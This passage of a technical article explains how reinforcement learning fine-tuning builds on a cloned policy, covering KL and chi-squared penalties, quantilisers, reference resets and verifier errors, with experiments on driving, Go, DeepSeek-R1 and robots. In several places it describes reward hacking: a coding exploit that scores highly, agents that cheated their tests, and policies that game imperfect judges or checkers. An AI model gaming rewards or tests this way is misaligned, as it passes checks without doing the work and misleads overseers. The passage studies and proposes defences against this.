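| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain stays the same. The 10 could be any number, so a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the clone. If the huge rewards are errors and true quality has a light tail, such a policy is hardly better than the clone, because it behaves like the clone almost all the time.

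Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true quality without limit if the error and the true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely only for mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting for them brings the average quality back to its starting level.

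The rewards from two open reward models appeared to have light tails. The team scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions were close to normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for strings that Starling overrated, but using the best one in 1 percent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

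Those tests can't rule out a heavy tail, because no search covers more than a tiny fraction of possible texts. But they suggest that the overoptimisation curves in the previous section have a different cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on learned rewards works as well as it does.

Limiting the size of the reward, as a test that returns only 0 or 1 already does, prevents the heavy-tailed failure completely. But in some tasks the real stakes are heavy-tailed too. If a trading agent's rewards stop at a fixed limit, a very large loss is penalised no more than a loss that just reaches the limit. A limit also doesn't prevent the coding exploit, since all three rewards there lie between 0.5 and 1.

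### Penalising the states an agent reaches

The usual penalty compares the fine-tuned policy's action probabilities with the clone's in each state, but small changes in action can add up over a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. A proxy reward that counts the cost of insulin favours slightly smaller doses. Each dose stays close to what the base policy would give, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

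They propose penalising changes in the *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right],$$

where $\mu_0$ belongs to the base policy. This punishes rare behaviour much more. Suppose a policy has raised a one-in-a-thousand action to 10 percent and then raises it to 50. The KL divergence grows from 0.37 to 2.76, and the chi-squared divergence from 9.8 to 249.

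The change yields a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

provided that the new policy does nothing to which the base policy gives zero probability. With $r=0.9$, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 2, the true gain is at least 0.43. With a divergence of 10, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a comparable guarantee.

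They tested the idea in simulation. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

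The ordinary penalty prevented disaster in all three tasks but brought essentially no improvement in two of them. On insulin, most of the benefit came from including states in the penalty, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, nearly as good as chi-squared. These results make every method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best *true* reward, which designers normally can't measure. A penalty that includes states also needs an extra network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's, and that network's errors weaken the guarantee.

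For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because its actions determine the whole text. In that setting, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, which is within the variation between runs. The distinction matters more for agents that use tools or act over many turns, where the same small change in each action can lead to very different situations.

### Quantilisers and asking for help

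A more direct way to contain rare exploits is to cap how much any action's probability can grow. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, the *quantiliser*, in 2016. It ranks the clone's actions by reward, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share $q$ of the clone's probability, and samples from them in proportion to the clone's probabilities.

With $q=0.1$ in the coding example, the top tenth consists of the exploit (0.1 percent) and the careful fix (9.9 percent), so the quantiliser chooses the careful fix 99 percent of the time and the exploit 1 percent. Its KL divergence from the clone is $\ln 10=2.3$ nats. A policy that maximises reward at the same divergence uses the exploit about 42 percent of the time, because it can use most of the allowed divergence to make the highest-scoring action more likely.

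A quantiliser multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$, so the expected harm from any kind of action is at most $1/q$ times the clone's. With $q = 0.1$ the limit is tenfold, the same as for drawing ten actions from the clone and taking the best-scoring one. The limit weakens quickly over a long task, since an agent that applies the rule separately at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence $10^{20}$ times as likely. Applying the rule once to whole sequences avoids this, but then the agent can only choose among sequences that the clone produces reasonably often. The limit is also relative to the clone, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the clone already makes too often.

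Cohen and colleagues address that last problem with a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over them. If one hypothesis assigns a 1 percent probability to deleting files and another assigns zero, the imitator gives deletion zero. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent stops and asks the demonstrator what to do.

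If the set contains the true description of the demonstrator, which the method can ensure with high probability, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. This would not otherwise follow, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The agent also asks for help less and less often, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum.

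No one can yet compute this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with the method. A group of separately trained clones might approximate the imitator, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because all the clones might miss the same possibility. The method also needs people on hand to answer, and it limits how far an agent can surpass them.

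### Moving the reference

In long training runs, the policy moves further from a fixed clone as it improves, and according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) the penalty eventually dominates the objective and progress stalls. ProRL, the NVIDIA project described earlier, dealt with this by occasionally replacing the reference policy, from which the penalty measures distance, with a recent copy of the policy being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes doing the same when scores on programming problems suddenly fell, or when progress stopped and the KL divergence jumped.

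Each replacement of the reference lets the policy move further from the demonstrators. If training reaches the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ and then starts again with that policy as the reference, it multiplies the clone's probabilities by $e^{r/0.1}$ twice. This gives the same policy as a single run at $\beta=0.05$, so in the coding example one replacement raises the exploit's probability from 11 to 93 percent.

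In practice, moving the reference can still work better than weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. For a model with 1 billion weights, replacing the reference at intervals raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed penalty strength matched it. A model with 1.5 billion weights from another family gained nothing, at 82.0 percent against 82.5.

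Their explanation is that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy loses much of the reward. Continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the policy to flatter regions, where they found the reward model to be more accurate. They then replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient. This *gradient regularisation* also favours flat regions, but it doesn't hold the policy near the clone.

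### Dropping the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. Since then, developers have differed on whether to use one. Ackermann and colleagues report that by 2025 the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo had dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team had kept it for stability. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls the penalty common in training on checkable rewards, but *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets $\beta$ to zero, following other recent work.

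The argument for dropping it is that a reliable check leaves little error to guard against, while the penalty still slows learning. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on school-level mathematics. One reward checked the final answer by rule. The other came from a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on new problems:

| Reward | Model size (weights) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
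|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. With the judge, the larger model fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent without a penalty. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, though gradient regularisation gave better results. In the smaller model's unpenalised run, the answers filled with brackets and invented formatting tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. These are small models, and the larger one had only one run per setting. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour an exploit that lies in a flat region.

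A checkable reward can still be wrong, as the coding agents that cheated their tests showed. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a checker that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. They point out that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If a clone passes the check half the time, their bounds guarantee that the rate of accepted errors will change by less than 10 percentage points only when the penalty strength $\beta$ is at least 25. At that strength, the best policy under the penalty passes the check only 51 percent of the time.

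The closed-form optimum is more favourable than this bound. Correct answers and wrong answers that pass earn the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the clone. This protects well if the demonstrators were honest and the clone rarely cheats. But if a third of the clone's passing answers are cheats, a third will still be cheats after training.

Reducing the errors that the checker accepts takes information that neither the checker nor the penalty provides. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite digits, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The model started with equal shares of correct answers and wrong answers that passed the check. After GRPO training, 99.4 percent of its answers passed the check, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the team audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results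 to make the errors less likely, 95.2 percent of the model's answers were correct.

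## When do the two stages beat one stage?

In their power-plant experiments, Pramita and O'Sullivan trained schedulers by imitation alone, by reward alone and by both, all on the same task. The demonstrations were near-optimal schedules that an exact solver had found for 300 training cases. This is how the policies compared with the solver on 100 new cases:

| Scheduler | Cost of running the generators | The same, with penalties for not matching demand |
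|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.9% lower | 253% higher |
| Reward alone | 43.5% higher | 48% higher |
| Imitation, then cautious reward training | 2.6% higher | 5.2% higher |
| Simple rule: cheapest generators first | 7.1% higher | 10.1% higher |

The imitation-learned policy copied about 99 percent of the solver's decisions. Its running costs were lower than the solver's only because compounding errors left 1.4 percent of demand unserved. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning corrected this shortfall within 100,000 steps by keeping one or two more generators on. An agent trained with reinforcement learning alone still ran about twice as many generators as it needed after a million steps.

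The combined policy was also trained with smaller updates and no entropy bonus. Pramita and O'Sullivan tried each setting separately on agents trained from scratch, and neither helped, so starting from the cloned policy probably accounts for most of the difference.

Reward training also made the policy's confidence more reliable. Each policy selected generators for the solver to leave off, which shortens the solver's search. When both policies fixed the same number of decisions, the clone's choices raised costs by 0.60 percent on average and 27.9 percent in the worst case, compared with 0.19 and 4.5 percent for the fine-tuned policy. The solver ran somewhat faster with the clone's choices.

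### Driving in difficult traffic

An earlier comparison, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), used recordings of over 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss under an existing Waymo planner.

The reward covered only safety:

$$R=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\,0)+\text{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0).$$

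Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, negative while the car is on the road. The car loses points when it comes within a metre of either. Lu and colleagues left everything else, such as keeping up with traffic and obeying signals, to imitation. Their method makes one cloning update for every eight reward updates throughout training, so it tests the combination of imitation and reward but not whether cloning should come first.

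The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road after training on the hardest 10 percent of scenes. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains a policy in the simulator to reach the same states as human drivers.

| Training | Hardest 1% of scenes | Hardest 10% | Full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
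| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination failed 55 percent less often than cloning and 38 percent less often than MGAIL. On the full test set, MGAIL did slightly better than the combination, though the gap was within the variation between runs. Adding reward therefore helped most in dangerous scenes, which are rare in the demonstrations.

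More demonstrations of ordinary driving would not have closed the gap between imitation alone and imitation combined with reinforcement learning. A policy cloned from all 6.4 million training segments failed on 9.7 percent of the hardest scenes, and one cloned from 400,000 difficult segments failed on 5.8 percent. The combined method failed on 3.6 percent with only 40,000 segments.

The combined policy covered less distance because it wasn't rewarded for making progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the car much less safe, but a large one hurt performance.

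Two sets of experiments from 2026, Shi and colleagues' robot experiments and the anchored self-play driving tests, also support combining imitation learning with reinforcement learning. In the driving tests, however, the human data mainly reduced at-fault collisions.

### When judging is easier than producing

It is less obvious why reward training should help language models. Given a fixed set of human comparisons between answers, designers can train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the policy on its scores, or they can use a direct alignment method, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward model adds no information about what people prefer, because it learned everything from the same comparisons.

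Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer from the difference between their scores. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, that difference is

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)} .$$

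The right-hand side contains only the policy $\pi^*$ and the clone $\pi_0$. Fitting the scores to the comparisons and then finding the best policy therefore gives the same policy as fitting the policy's probabilities to the comparisons directly. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the two networks can represent the same reward functions.

In practice, the results differed when Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes started from the same clone and used the same human comparisons and the same algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer of each pair more likely relative to the other. The direct route applied DPO to those comparisons. On the other route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as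 the judge, the route through the reward model won by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or a fraction of them.

Both received the same number of updates, so that does not explain the gap. Training the policy on nearly three times as many posts barely helped.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is simpler than producing one, which they call a *generation-verification gap*. In their example of a maze, a network that judges routes only has to learn that a route must reach the exit without passing through walls, while a network that produces routes has to learn the right direction in every cell. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the rule but not all the directions. Reinforcement learning can then find the directions by trial and error, which takes computation but no further human judgements.

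If this is right, the advantage should disappear when producing an answer is as easy as judging it. The researchers tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, training through the reward model gained about 1 point. It gave no advantage when the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular reference summary. Computing that score requires the reference, and a writer who has the reference can copy it.

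Two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement, which could explain the first result. The second result is better evidence because another round of direct training still raised the score slightly. In another test, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which is expected if judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

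All these policies started from a clone, so the experiments help explain what reward training adds to a clone, but not whether the clone was necessary. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long planning, but they did not test such tasks.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, dropped the cloning stage. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it started from random weights and the rules of the game. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, using its network to choose which to explore. This search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its evaluation of each position towards the game's eventual result. The improved network made the next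 search stronger.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The imitation-trained network remained better at predicting human moves, so prediction accuracy was a poor measure of playing strength.

That experiment compares reward alone with imitation alone. The closest comparison with the two-stage recipe is a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and type of network but also human games and hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11. The match shows that human games were unnecessary, but not that they made Master weaker, because Master's features also differed.

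DeepMind (2017) also highlighted AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. This match is weaker evidence about the effect of human data because the two programs also had different network designs. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that the new design alone was worth about 1,200 Elo points, enough to win about 999 games in 1,000.

Demonstrations are unnecessary in Go for several reasons. The rules of the game provide an exact simulator. The reward, winning, is exactly what the designers want and is easy to find. Games are also quick to play, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of them in its first three days. A robot that needed one minute per attempt would take more than nine years to make as many attempts.

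### DeepSeek-R1 and the cold start

The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that mixed languages in its reasoning. It applied GRPO directly to a pretrained base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward checked the final answer by rule and gave equal weight to whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the required format. Over 10,400 updates, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

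The team hoped that leaving out human examples of reasoning would let the model find better methods of its own. But reward training started from a base model that had already learned to predict human writing. If that model had solved every training problem 15.6 percent of the time, 93 percent of the groups of 16 answers that GRPO compares would have contained at least one correct answer. A network with random weights would almost certainly never have written one. Pretraining had already solved the exploration problem, and a reliable check of the answers let reward training reinforce the correct ones.

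R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and its training did little for other uses, such as writing. For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore restored a small cloning stage, called the "cold start", which used thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then trained the model with rewards, adding one for the share of words in the intended language. This extra reward slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people preferred the result.

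The model then went through a second round of supervised fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, this round used about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning added learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

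DeepSeek thus did not need example answers to get correct mathematics, but it used them again to get readable reasoning and a broader range of skills, which checking the final answer does not measure.

### Keeping the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also help reinforcement learning without an imitation stage. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) introduces RLPD, which starts both the policy and the critic from random weights. Half of every training batch comes from recorded data and half from the agent's own experience. The critic can then learn from successful demonstrations which states and actions lead to reward.

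Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, use both the demonstrations and a clone. Their method, IBRL, freezes the clone and trains a separate policy from scratch. At each step, both propose an action, and the robot takes the one that the critic $Q$ rates higher:

$$a=\arg\max_{a'\in\{a_{\text{clone}},\,a_{\text{new}}\}}Q(s,a').$$

If the critic rates the clone's grasp at 0.6 and the new policy's at 0.2, the robot uses the clone's. As the new policy improves, the robot follows it more often. The critic also uses the higher-rated of the two actions when it estimates the value of the next state, so it can learn from what the clone would achieve there.

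Hu and colleagues compared IBRL with RLPD and with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a cloned policy trains on reward plus a cloning loss. All three used the same basic reinforcement learning components. On four fairly easy simulated tasks with three demonstrations each, IBRL and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both beat RLPD. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, only IBRL succeeded reliably within 500,000 practice steps.

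Two tests on real robot arms had very different results. In the first, the robot had to lift a foam block that lay at the edge of the camera's view, where it had not been in any demonstration. The cloned policy failed all 20 trials. After training with reinforcement learning, IBRL succeeded 95 percent of the time and the other two methods 80 and 75 percent.

In the other test, the robot had to hang a cloth on a hook. The clone succeeded 65 percent of the time. After two hours of practice, one of RLPD and ordinary fine-tuning reached only 15 percent and the other only 35 percent, so imitation alone beat the two-stage recipe on this task. The demonstrations were clean and consistent, but small differences in where the robot grasped or released the cloth could change the outcome completely, so two hours was too little practice. IBRL reached 85 percent. With 20 trials, its lead over the clone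 could be chance, but its lead over the other two methods is probably real.

*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends IBRL to teams of agents, using a clone of cooperative behaviour that a single person demonstrates.

### Should training protect the policy or the data?

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing between these approaches by comparing the pretrained policy's average return with the average return in the recorded data before reward training. It recommends protecting the policy if the policy's return is higher, and continuing to train on the data if the data's return is higher.

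They break the best result of a training run into three parts. Suppose the recorded attempts average 80 points and the clone averages 40. During reward training, the agent falls to 20 and later climbs to 90. Then

$$90 = 80 + (20-80) + (90-20).$$

The first term is the better of the two starting resources. The second is the drop from that level, which the researchers call a lack of *stability*. The third is the later improvement, or *plasticity*. The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict results on its own. But it shows why preserving a clone that scores 40 is a poor aim when the data contain behaviour that scores 80.

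They tested the rule in 63 settings, combining 21 simulated datasets with three kinds of pretraining, one of them behavioural cloning. To protect the policy, they either used a 5,000-step warm-up, as in WSRL, or discouraged unfamiliar actions. To keep the data, they drew half of each batch from the recordings, in some runs after resetting the networks to random weights. They compared the better method of each pair:

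| Before reward training | Protecting the policy won | No clear difference | Keeping the data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than the data | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy worse than the data | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings, or 71 percent. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27, and always keeping the data in 25. When the policy was worse than the data, resetting the networks beat keeping the pretrained weights in 13 of 23 settings.

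The critic's errors help explain the pattern. In one example where the policy was worse than the recorded data, dropping that data made the critic's error on it exceed 1,000, and the critic's estimates diverged. Where the policy was better than the data, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates recovered.

If every demonstration succeeds, any clone that sometimes fails is worse than its data. This is true of many robot clones, so the rule favours keeping their demonstrations. *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that language models are also worse than their data on very hard problems. On easier problems, a capable model may already match its examples, which would explain why developers often discard them before reward training. Li and colleagues have not tested the rule on language models, large robot policies, or methods such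 as IBRL and DSRL, which protect the clone's skills by freezing it.

### How comparisons mislead

Someone who compares schedulers only by their scores in training can choose the wrong one. With the random switching of training left on, and similar randomness applied to the simple rule, Pramita and O'Sullivan's agents had penalties 16 to 63 percent lower than the rule's, as measured by the training reward. With the randomness turned off, as it would be in use, the rule did better than every agent on the same reward, by a factor of about 1.6 to 5.

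Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in can hide faults or create them. Lu and colleagues trained and tested their cars among vehicles that replayed recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car was not where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Real drivers would probably have braked in some of these cases, so the simulator may have made the combined policy look worse than it was. A simulator can also make a policy look better than it is, as with the jerky furniture-assembling policy.

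Single-attempt success matters most for a robot that gets only one try. For a system that can check several answers, this measure can overstate how much reward training added. R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME was measured on single attempts, and the base model might have solved many of the same problems with more tries, as the starting models did in Yue and colleagues' tests.

A weak clone makes the second stage look better. On Waymo's hardest scenes, the combined policy trained on difficult segments failed 73 percent less often than a clone trained on all the data, but only 55 percent less often than a clone trained on the same difficult segments. Swamy and colleagues guarded against this problem by tuning their direct DPO baseline at length. The baseline scored well above earlier published results, but the method that used a reward model still scored higher.

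Competing methods for reward training need the same care. In one set of simulated tests by Hu and colleagues, RLPD and ordinary fine-tuning failed completely until the team added dropout, which randomly disables parts of the policy network during training. Both then largely solved the task, though they needed more practice than IBRL. The choice of clone also matters, because Kang and colleagues found that the checkpoint that scores best before reward training is often not the best one to start from.
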